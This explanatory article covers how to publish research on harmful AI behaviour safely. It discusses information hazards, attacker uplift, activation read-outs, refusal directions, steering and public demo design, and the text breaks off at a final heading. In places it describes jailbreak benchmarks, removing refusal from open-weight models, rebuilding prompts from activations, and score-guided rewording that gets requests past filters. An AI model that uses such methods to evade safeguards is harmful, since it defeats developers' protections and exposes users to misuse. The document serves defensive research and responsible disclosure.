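# How to publish research on harmful AI behaviour safely: demonstrations, model cards, data cards and dual-use review

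## What can go wrong when research on harmful AI behaviour is published?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, in a first stage of training called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on examples of acceptable replies, and many also add filters that check what users send and what the model returns. After this, a chatbot will often refuse dangerous requests.

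A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters would normally block. Some people write jailbreaks to get the forbidden content. Security researchers also write them to understand a weakness and then guard against it, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). Red-teaming is organised testing in which people attack a system as an adversary would, so that the weaknesses they find can be fixed.

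Research on harmful AI behaviour produces harmful outputs, meaning text or code from a model that would help someone cause harm. If a model wrote instructions for fraud, for example, readers nearly always need to know that it did, but they rarely need the instructions themselves.

Researchers produce this material for several reasons. Some need it to measure how often models respond unsafely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and obtaining either figure required letting the models produce unsafe text. Other researchers look for causes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026)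 trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about misbehaving AI to see whether such text makes a model behave worse.

Research published as a warning can also help people who want to misuse AI. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well AI companies' safeguards hold up against misuse, and found that some are solid while others can be "jailbroken quickly and cheaply". That finding would be useful to customers and governments, but also to a terrorist, who, as FAR.AI itself observes, could look for a model that will help.

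The usual name for this problem is "information hazard", a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false rumours about what a chatbot can do. The paper catalogues the ways in which true information can cause harm, but expressly leaves open how common or serious they are.

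### The five layers of a publication

A paper on harmful behaviour contains several kinds of information that carry different risks. It includes a claim, aggregate numbers and a description of the method. Its writers may also release artifacts, meaning everything besides the paper's text, such as prompts, data, code, model parameters and transcripts. The harmful outputs are either in the paper or in the researchers' files. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) described a similar scale for AI research in general, from basic insights to easy-to-use tools, and argued that different levels help different people.

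A claim such as "this kind of chatbot will write fraudulent messages" mostly helps defenders, because it shows developers where to look. It can also help attackers, because showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. He also describes an attention hazard, in which a paper shortens an adversary's search by pointing to the most promising of countless options. Neither side learns much when the weakness is already well known. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

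Aggregate numbers let developers see whether a repair worked and let buyers compare products. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtained a harmful output. When these numbers are broken down by company, attackers can also use them to find the weakest product. For example, FAR.AI estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole domain of requests, for each model and domain. Buyers can use these estimates to compare safety, but attackers can use them to pick the cheapest target. Pooling numbers over many models removes most of their usefulness to attackers, but also much of their usefulness to developers and buyers.

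The benefits and risks of publishing a description of the method are more evenly balanced. Developers can hardly fix a weakness without knowing how it works, and other researchers can't repeat an experiment that nobody described. But a skilled attacker can rebuild an attack from a good description, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even purely defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, may help someone evade detection. The risk depends largely on whether the text contains everything a reader needs to carry out the attack, and on whether would-be attackers read and understand research papers. Shevlane and Dafoe include both factors in a theoretical framework but did not measure them.

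The reasons for and against release are both strongest for artifacts. Researchers want them for checking results, and low-skilled attackers want them because somebody else has already done the work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned published descriptions of attacks into runnable modules so that everyone could compare models on equal terms, and acknowledged that this "may lower the barrier for misuse". Researchers also differ in which artifacts they release. *JailBound* (2026), another jailbreak study, released its code but withheld attack records, generated prompts and model checkpoints. Maple and colleagues withheld the code as well.

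Publishing harmful outputs barely helps defenders, because the developer already has the model and can reproduce the behaviour once it knows the mechanism. An attacker, however, gets material that is ready to use. Bostrom would class this as a data hazard, and his example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Some milder outputs are exceptions. For example, anyone can write a racist insult unaided, so publishing one doesn't help attackers, though it may well upset readers.

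### Uplift, and a parcel scam

AI safety researchers use the word "uplift" for what an attacker gains beyond what they could already do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual sense, an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. For publications the meaning is slightly different, because the increase comes from access to the paper.

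In an invented case, a researcher discovers that a chatbot can be made to write fake delivery-firm text messages that ask for a small fee to release a parcel, which it normally refuses to do. She can publish this finding in two ways.

| Layer | Low-uplift version | High-uplift version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot can write convincing parcel scams | The same |
| Numbers | 41 of 50 attempts worked, pooled over three models | Success rate for each model, weakest first |
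| Method | The general kind of weakness | Every step, in order |
| Artifacts | The scoring rules | The jailbreak, with a script that runs it in bulk |
| Outputs | "A message that posed as a courier and asked for a fee" | A hundred finished messages, ranked by how well they fool people |

The claim is the same in both columns, but the amount of work the paper saves a fraudster differs. Maple and colleagues similarly ask whether a disclosure merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

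One can put numbers on this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio:

efficacy uplift = (expected probability of attack success with AI) / (expected probability of attack success at baseline)

A publication's uplift is an attacker's chance of success after reading it divided by his chance without it. Suppose a beginner fools 1 recipient in 1,000 with his own messages and 4 in 1,000 with the ranked messages from the high-uplift version. His uplift is 4. With the low-uplift version he still fools 1 in 1,000, so his uplift is 1, meaning no improvement. An experienced gang that already fools 4 in 1,000 gets an uplift of 1 from either version. Shevlane and Dafoe describe those who benefit most as being in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Ready-made artifacts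 and outputs extend that zone to people with hardly any skill.

The ratio measures success per attempt, so it misses the harm from making more attempts. If the bulk script lets the gang send 100,000 messages instead of 10,000 at the same success rate, the uplift is still 1, but the number of victims rises from 40 to 400.

The baseline for judging added risk is also disputed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that worries about "material uplift", meaning help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and criticises the company for never specifying how much is material. Researchers reason similarly about their own papers. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaks with coercive control between people, reproduces the text of an existing jailbreak because its analysis depends on that text. The paper argues that jailbreaks already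 circulate widely in the communities that trade them, and that publishing it was more likely to give security researchers new angles than to help the attacks spread.

That argument is reasonable, but two objections limit it. Bostrom holds that repeating a public idea can still do harm by drawing attention to it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing does less harm when attackers already share the knowledge among themselves, but they don't discount the harm because other researchers have published the same knowledge or soon will. If each team compares its paper only with the previous one, every paper looks harmless, yet the field as a whole still gives attackers the complete method. They suggest that researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

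### Five separate harms

The most obvious harm is that someone copies the published content and uses it. The severity depends heavily on the subject. Maple and colleagues judged each category of material by its worst realistic outcome and asked, among other things, whether attackers lack information or physical means. Parcel scams need no rare knowledge or materials, but weapons of mass destruction require specialised knowledge, so text about them deserves far more caution.

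Publishing the method used to elicit harmful content can do more damage than publishing the content itself, even though the method looks less harmful. A published scam message helps with one kind of scam, but the jailbreak that produced it may work for many other requests that the model would have refused, and some jailbreaks work on several models. If the model is open-weight, its developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

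The remaining harms don't require an attacker at all, so a calculation of uplift will miss them.

Published tests lose their value when developers train on them, either deliberately or because the tests were in text collected from the web. The model's score then improves without a gain in its general robustness. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can also tune a model against the automated judges that grade its answers. They cite a finding that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. MLCommons's ordinary safety test, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, therefore has a public practice set and a private official one.

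Research text can also end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic described a case in the 2025 system card (the safety report published with a major model) for Claude Opus 4. The company had earlier taken part in experiments that placed a model in a fictional story about its own training, and about 150,000 transcripts from them were public. These transcripts entered the new model's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes treated details of the story, including an invented chicken company, as real. Further training largely removed the behaviour, and Anthropic thought broader effects very unlikely. But the company could also no longer rely on tests related to that research for this model.

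It is less clear whether writing about bad AI behaviour makes models worse in general. Tice and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on text that included roughly 1% invented documents about misbehaving AI. The model made misaligned choices on 51% of two-option test questions, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate was 40% for both models, and after the usual later training the model with the added documents did better than the one without. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, reducing the rate from 45% to 9%. For an ordinary research paper, this general risk looks like a weaker concern than the specific risk from large sets of transcripts.

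Finally, the material can distress people. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid account sets off psychological processes that a dry one would not. He gives no data on readers or on annotators, who label model responses in categories such as suicide and hate so that researchers can check their automated judges. A content warning like the one in *JailBound* lets readers stop, but it does little for annotators, whose job requires them to keep reading.

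### What secrecy costs

Withholding research also carries risks. Bostrom himself writes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it. He also repeats an old complaint about secrecy in defence work, that insiders gain status from holding secrets and so have a motive to keep too many.

Keeping findings about harmful behaviour secret also prevents the outside checks they need. Three of the models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than they had to plain requests. Those models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. The automated judges, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, may also have distorted the comparison. Only someone with access to the evidence can tell which explanation is right. Maple and colleagues withhold their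 attack prompts from the public but keep them available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, because they think verification shouldn't rest on a developer's own word.

A developer cannot repair a weakness it does not know about, but it is harder to predict how much repair disclosure will lead to. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a company can often fix a flaw in ordinary software within weeks and send the fix to every user, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. They expected a weaker benefit in AI. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least retrain it or add a filter for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, disclosure can still warn the people running copies to add their own safeguards, while secrecy leaves them exposed to anyone who finds the weakness independently.

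## How can a picture of a model's internal state stand in for the harmful text?

A language model does many calculations on a request before it writes the first word of a reply. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record these calculations and plot a summary of them, which researchers call a read-out. The researcher in the parcel-scam example could use a read-out to show that the chatbot processes a request for a fake delivery message differently from a request for a birthday greeting, without letting it write the fake message.

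### From prompt to plot

A model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat software adds a few more, some of which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model then passes all the tokens through a stack of layers. Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which in a model of this size is a list of thousands of numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 20 × 32 = 640 lists.

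The model processes the prompt before it writes any reply, so the researcher can save its internal state as lists of numbers, reduce each list to a single number, plot the results and stop the program before any harmful output exists. Nobody has to store, redact or read that output. She still needs harmful prompts, but public test sets contain plenty, and a request for a scam is much less useful to a fraudster than the scam itself.

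Some read-outs don't even need the activations. Models tend to begin refusals with a few stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the point where the reply would start and added up the probabilities of the tokens that open those phrases. If P is the sum, then

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

The score is about 2.9 when P is 0.95, 0 when P is 0.5, and about −2.9 when P is 0.05. For a small Google model, the probability of the single token "I", as in "I cannot", was enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

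This shortcut suits older chat models better than current ones. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in these models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so a score taken before the reasoning starts captures only part of what determines whether the model refuses.

### The mathematics of a linear read-out

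The usual way to turn an activation into one number is to compare averages. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation at the same layer and token each time. She then computes

r = (mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests), scaled to length 1

score = activation · r

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The vector r is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Arditi and colleagues used this formula in 2024, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to other reasons for not answering, such as ambiguous questions.

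Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (2, 3) and a harmless mean of (0.5, 1). The difference is (1.5, 2), and its length is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with r, so the harmful mean scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and the harmless mean scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The midpoint, 2.35, can serve as a dividing line. A new prompt with activation (1, 2.5) scores 2.6 and falls on the harmful side, while a prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0 and falls on the harmless side.

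The gap between the two means, 2.5 here, is a useful unit because activations are larger in some models than in others. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) scales its interventions to each model's gap so that they are comparable across models.

The score discards nearly everything else about the activation. A prompt at (6, 0) scores 3.6, the same as the average harmful request, although it lies twice as far from that average as the average harmless request does. Discarding this information makes a score safe to print, but it also means that two prompts with equal scores may have little in common.

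Many papers plot cosine similarity instead, which divides the score by the length of the activation so that it falls between −1 and 1. In the example above, the two means have cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.984, so a plot of them would show almost no difference even though the plain scores differ greatly. Captions should therefore state which quantity the figure shows.

Researchers should also state how they chose the layer and the token. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to get a candidate direction for every layer and every token that the chat template adds after the user's message. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and 5 such tokens, which gave 160 candidates, and they picked one by testing on 32 further requests of each kind. The best of 160 candidates will look good partly by luck, so the published plot should use prompts that played no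 part in the search. Arditi and colleagues kept their final test sets separate for this reason.

### Five displays and what they give away

A **token heat map** prints a passage and colours each token by its score. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), shades from white to orange show where a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Readers can check at a glance whether the colour falls on the right words. However, a heat map also publishes the passage itself. If the passage is a harmful prompt, the colours also show an attacker which words the read-out reacts to, and so which words to avoid. A researcher can keep most of the heat map's value by colouring a harmless passage instead, or by replacing the sensitive words with labels such as "[sum of money]".

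**Layer-by-layer curves** plot the average score at each layer, with one line for each group of prompts. Arditi and colleagues used one to study a jailbreak on Qwen 1.8B, a small open-weight model. They plotted the cosine similarity with the refusal direction for 128 harmful requests, the same requests with the jailbreak added, the same requests with random text of equal length added, and 128 harmless requests. The line for plain harmful requests was high, and the jailbreak lowered it close to the harmless line. Random text left it high, so the drop wasn't simply an effect of adding text.

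Readers can follow that argument without seeing the jailbreak or any of the replies. Curves reveal little of the harmful text because each point averages many prompts. Averaging also hides how much individual prompts vary, so a band showing the spread is worth adding. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that this curve covered only one model and one jailbreak.

A **scatter plot** can show each prompt as a dot. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) plotted requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, with a harmfulness score on the horizontal axis and a refusal score on the vertical axis. Each score is the activation's cosine similarity to the average of one group minus its similarity to the average of the opposite group, averaged over all layers. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused got low harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests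 that it had accepted still got positive ones.

A picture of a model's internal state can show whether the model refused a request because it mistook it for a harmful one or because it reacted to a superficial cue. The text of the refusal looks the same in both cases, and the two faults need different fixes. Zhao and colleagues call their score the model's "belief" about harm, but the score is a difference of similarities, which doesn't support so strong a word. Plotting the states as points reveals very little of the harmful text unless the paper labels the points with the prompts.

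**Feature activations.** A feature is a pattern in activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Researchers often find features by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, under a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

activation ≈ constant + (weight 1 × direction 1) + (weight 2 × direction 2) + …

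Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, called features. On average, fewer than 300 features had non-zero weights on a given token. The weighted sums of these features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the picture left out up to 35%. When a feature had a large weight, the text nearly always matched its label, but small weights were less specific. The bridge feature, for instance, had small weights on text about other San Francisco landmarks.

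A bar chart of named features is easy for a layperson to read, but it can mislead if the names are poor. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 features of a 3-billion-parameter model in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They tested the labels by asking another model to predict, from the label alone, where a feature would respond. With the best of three labelling models, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The paper opens with a warning that its feature labels and example passages include offensive language. Researchers usually explain a feature by printing the passages that trigger it most strongly, and for a harmful concept those passages are harmful text. A short description of the passages is safer. Weng and colleagues also offer an interactive tool, which raises the separate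 problem of what visitors may type into it.

**Attribution graphs** estimate which parts of the model produced a result. Features or components appear as nodes, and arrows between them show estimated influence, ending at the token the model is about to write. The simplest kind of attribution uses the linear score. An activation is the sum of what the model's components have added to it, so its score is the sum of their scores. If one component contributed (1.5, 1) and another (0.5, 2), the activation is (2, 3), as in the earlier example. The components score 1.7 and 1.9, for a total of 3.6.

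Arditi and colleagues used this sum to find the eight components that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. The sum counts only direct contributions, so it misses a component's influence through later ones. Fuller graphs are meant to include these indirect effects, but their arrows are estimates that still need to be confirmed by experiment. Of the five displays, this one is the most useful for tampering with an open-weight model, because it shows where in the model a safeguard operates. A paper can often report how concentrated the effect is without naming the components.

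### The recorded activations are more sensitive than the plot

Other researchers may want the recorded activations to recheck a figure, but releasing them can amount to releasing the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in models of the usual design, different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and gives a procedure for rebuilding the exact prompt from them. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, which is several pages of English. Using activations from deeper layers did not protect the prompts, and the attacks still recovered text of similar meaning when added noise had badly damaged the model's later output. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concluded that the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small and old model, are "as sensitive as the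 original text".

Publishing a model's next-token probabilities can also reveal the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) recovered hidden prompts from these probabilities over several steps of text generation. In one case it recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for earlier methods. A researcher who uses the refusal score from Arditi and colleagues should therefore publish the score but withhold the full table of probabilities behind it.

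A single score is much safer because there are far fewer possible scores than prompts. A score between −10 and 10, rounded to two decimal places, has 2,001 possible values, while there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000. One score could at most help somebody pick a prompt from a short list they already had. A heat map reveals more because it has a score for every token. The inversion studies start from full activations or probabilities, so they don't show how much a row of scores reveals, but using a few broad colour bands instead of exact values is an easy precaution.

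Researchers can also redact figures in other ways. Templeton and colleagues left the units off certain plots and did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for a mix of safety and commercial reasons.

### Making a model refuse ordinary requests

A gap between two groups of scores shows that harmful and harmless requests look different inside the model, but not that this difference affects what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

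Researchers can steer a model using entirely harmless material. Arditi and colleagues took ordinary requests and added the difference between the two means to the activations at one layer. In the two-number example, adding (1.5, 2) to (0.5, 1) gives (2, 3). This moves the average harmless request to the average harmful one and raises its score from 1.1 to 3.6. When they made this change for 100 everyday instructions on each of 13 open-weight models, the models began to refuse the instructions. A Google model normally listed three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the change it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

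Anybody can print that reply in a paper or show it on a slide. The reply is also better evidence than a plot, because the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour changed as a result.

Zhao and colleagues used harmless requests to test whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. They extracted a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's message and a refusal direction from the last token that the chat software adds. Steering Llama 3 along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal, so the two directions might have been the same. To separate them, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

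For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights in my room", the right answer is "No". On Qwen2, another open-weight model, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that only the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, and that the refusal direction mainly encouraged words of refusal. The experiment needed no dangerous text. The two directions produced similar refusal rates on Llama 3, but on Qwen2 and Llama 2, steering along the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than steering along the refusal direction.

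Steering needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered with randomly chosen features as well as refusal features. The random features had much weaker effects, which did not grow steadily as the push got stronger. It also helps to read some of the replies. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and acknowledged that this doesn't check whether the reply makes sense.

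The harmless test shows that a direction is enough to cause refusal, but not that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. Arditi and colleagues also found that refusal can be switched off, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) notes that models modified to remove refusal are publicly available across the major model families. A researcher who only wants to show that a read-out tracks something real needs only the harmless test.

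### Does refusal really lie along one direction?

Arditi and colleagues claimed in their title that a single direction mediates refusal, and supported the claim with experiments on 13 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They were more cautious in the discussion, where they called the result an "existence proof" and wrote that the meaning of the direction was unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

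*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found a more complicated structure by searching for directions with optimisation instead of taking averages. It found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affected refusal. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions with no negative amounts. The paper also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other when researchers steer along them, so a diagram with two perpendicular arrows doesn't prove that there are two separate mechanisms.

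Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of requests that lack information and of requests the model cannot carry out. Each category gave its own direction, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect. Google's Gemma 2 refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. The refusals differed in style. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from safety categories produced warnings about harm or illegality.

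Joad and colleagues describe this as one shared control knob over a richer internal structure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety had separate directions, and that adding either one generally made models refuse more. The effect was large in Llama models and smaller in Gemma models.

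Researchers still disagree on how distinct harmfulness and refusal are inside a model. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. *Behavior Beyond Text* found 0.69 to 0.86 across five models and concluded that the two largely share a direction. The results may differ partly because Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens. The layer also matters. *HARC* (2026) compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B and found that they separate only in certain layers.

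The 2024 claim is better supported as a claim about controlling refusal than as one about how models represent it. Pushing the internal state along one direction can make many open-weight models refuse, but that direction is one of several, and its meaning is uncertain. Joad and colleagues tested only three models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and make no claim about much larger ones. Outsiders can't take these measurements on models whose developers keep the parameters private. A careful caption would therefore read "a direction associated with refusal in this model, at this layer" rather than "the refusal direction".

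### Where pictures mislead

**The score may measure something other than harm.** A read-out picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and harm may not be the only difference. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise dangerous prompts about biological weapons. One of its strongest signs of a harmless prompt was a feature for academic formatting instructions, because those instructions happened to appear mostly in the harmless prompts of the artificial training data. The classifier's scores would have looked excellent on a plot of similar data, and the researchers found the flaw only because they could see what the feature responded to. They present their results as preliminary.

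The risk is obvious whenever harmful prompts come from one collection and harmless prompts from another, as they did for Arditi and colleagues, because collections also differ in length, topic and tone. Weng and colleagues reduced it by using 10,000 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair differ, as far as possible, only in the concept under study. Researchers can also test for the problem with harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as the one about the lights.

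Many read-outs use only the last token of the prompt, on the assumption that all the relevant information is available there. A low score at that token doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the harm, because the evidence may be at earlier tokens. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined whether the same kind of read-out could detect such evidence in jailbreak prompts that a last-token read-out had failed to flag.

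**A single summary figure can make a poor detector look good.** Papers often report the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* warns that this figure can hide large differences when false alarms must be rare. If a service receives 10,000 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts raises 100 false alarms for at most 10 real cases. A plot of the full distribution of scores, with the threshold for flagging marked, lets readers see what share of harmless prompts would be flagged.

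Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to flag requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals, with uneven results. The score caught 75% of requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specially for this task. On requests that used a set template, the score caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

A flat map of a model's activations distorts the distances between them. Four activations can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a flat page some must be drawn too close together or too far apart. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and flattening them can create clusters or hide them. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this distortion by defining each axis with a formula, so a dot's position has a definite meaning, though it leaves out the rest of the activation.

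In other maps, distance may not measure anything inside the model. Weng and colleagues plot their features so that neighbours are similar in meaning, but in their figure for adult content, dots are close together because their labels are worded similarly. Those labels only loosely predict how the features behave, so a neat cluster on such a map is weak evidence about how the model organises the subject.

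**A picture doesn't show that the output would have been dangerous.** Read-outs describe how the model processed a request. Even if they correctly predict that the model won't refuse, they don't show whether its reply would have been accurate or useful to a criminal. Arditi and colleagues met this problem when they graded replies, so they scored each reply separately for refusal and safety. In one case, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat did not refuse, but explained that the Earth is round. In another, the reply opened with a phrase of refusal and then supplied a harmful outline.

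Features have the same limit. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and for dangerous content, including biological weapons, but warned readers not to infer much from them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A chart with a bar for "fraud" shows that the model has an internal pattern for fraud, as any model trained on news articles should. The researcher still has to generate the scam message in private and have somebody judge it before claiming that it would have worked.

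## What should a live public demo let visitors do?

A live demo is a web page where visitors can try a model or a read-out. The parcel-scam researcher might build one around her read-out. The builder doesn't control everything that appears on the page, because visitors choose at least part of the input and the model may write something nobody has checked. The potential for harm depends mostly on what visitors can enter and what the page sends back.

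### One request, from the browser and back

Suppose a visitor asks the demo about a text message from a courier. His browser sends the request to the researcher's server, which runs the model and sends back a response. The researcher has a decision to make at each stage.

The first is whether visitors pick from a menu or type whatever they like. A template with five senders, four excuses and three tones gives her 60 prompts. She can run them all beforehand and publish the saved results, so the public page doesn't need to run a model. Visitors may suspect that she kept only the prompts that worked, but she can reduce that suspicion by publishing her selection rule and including prompts on which the read-out fails. A text box lets sceptics try their own examples, but it also lets visitors send any other kind of request.

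A demo with a text box needs an input filter, a classifier that checks each request before the model processes it. In this case the filter has to accept requests about parcel scams and reject those about weapons. If a visitor writes about suicide, it should show a helpline instead of running the request.

The researcher next decides how much the model may write. If the demo only displays a read-out, the server can stop before the model writes any of its reply. A few tokens will show whether the reply opens like a refusal, but some replies that do so go on to comply. A short limit achieves little if visitors can keep asking for the next few tokens. A full reply is the most convincing evidence, but it also carries the most risk.

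If the model does write a full reply, an output classifier should check all of it before the server sends any of it. Many chat services send text as the model writes it, so if the classifier stops a reply halfway, the visitor has already seen the first half. Even a classifier that catches 95% of harmful replies will let 100 through if visitors get the model to write 2,000 of them. The server can avoid leaking replies by returning only a label, such as "complied" or "refused", though some labels may be wrong.

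The server has to remove any text that visitors shouldn't see before it responds. If a designer only blurs a passage or covers it with a grey box, the passage still reaches the visitor's computer. Visitors can read it with their browser's developer tools, or write a short script that requests the same data without opening the page. They can read fields that the page never displays in the same ways, such as a complete reply sent along with its score. If the menu names its prompts only by topic, the server should also withhold raw activations and token probabilities, because researchers have rebuilt prompts from both.

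Finally, she decides what to record and how many requests to allow. Logs help her notice misuse but also collect harmful prompts and personal details, so she should tell visitors what she keeps and delete it after a fixed period. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Neuronpedia, a public website for looking inside language models, saves searches and steering results so that it can show them again without recomputing them. Other people can see them only if the user shares a link. The site doesn't save one-time tests of how strongly a feature responds to a piece of text. That makes sense for a cache, but a log meant to catch misuse would need those tests, because many small tests in a row are a typical sign of someone probing a safeguard.

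### How an exact score can guide an attacker

If the demo prints an exact harmfulness score for any text, and a chatbot's developer blocks requests using a similar score, a visitor can repeatedly reword a blocked request, keeping each change that lowers the score. After enough rounds, the developer's filter may let the request through. Security researchers call this a score-based attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, notes that the attacker can work from the scores without access to the model's parameters.

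Coarser scores make this much harder. Suppose a request scores 3.6 and each successful rewording lowers the score by 0.05. With exact scores, the visitor sees every improvement. If the page reports only "low" (below 2), "middle" (2 to 3) or "high" (above 3), he has to find 12 improvements before the answer changes, without knowing which rewordings helped. An exact score with 2,001 possible values can convey up to log₂ 2,001 ≈ 11 bits per request, while three bands convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

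*Blacklight* (2020), a paper on defences, observed the same effect in attacks on classifiers, where the number of requests an attack needs depends on how much the target reveals. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attackers who see only the final label often need up to tens of thousands of very similar requests. With a limit of 30 requests an hour, 10,000 requests would take one visitor about two weeks, and their similarity would make them easy to spot in a log, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Much of this research concerns images, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, so the figures are only a rough guide for text.

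Returning only labels still reveals some information. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) studied a different kind of attack, which infers facts about a model's training data, and found that the attack leaked less when the model returned only labels but could still work. Offering only fixed prompts prevents visitors from using the labels to test new wording.

These precautions matter most when outsiders can't compute the score themselves. If the model is open-weight and the researcher has published the direction behind the score, attackers can compute exact scores on their own machines as often as they like. Showing exact scores in the demo then helps them little, but it could help them a lot if the model is a company's private one.

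### Steering on a harmless subject

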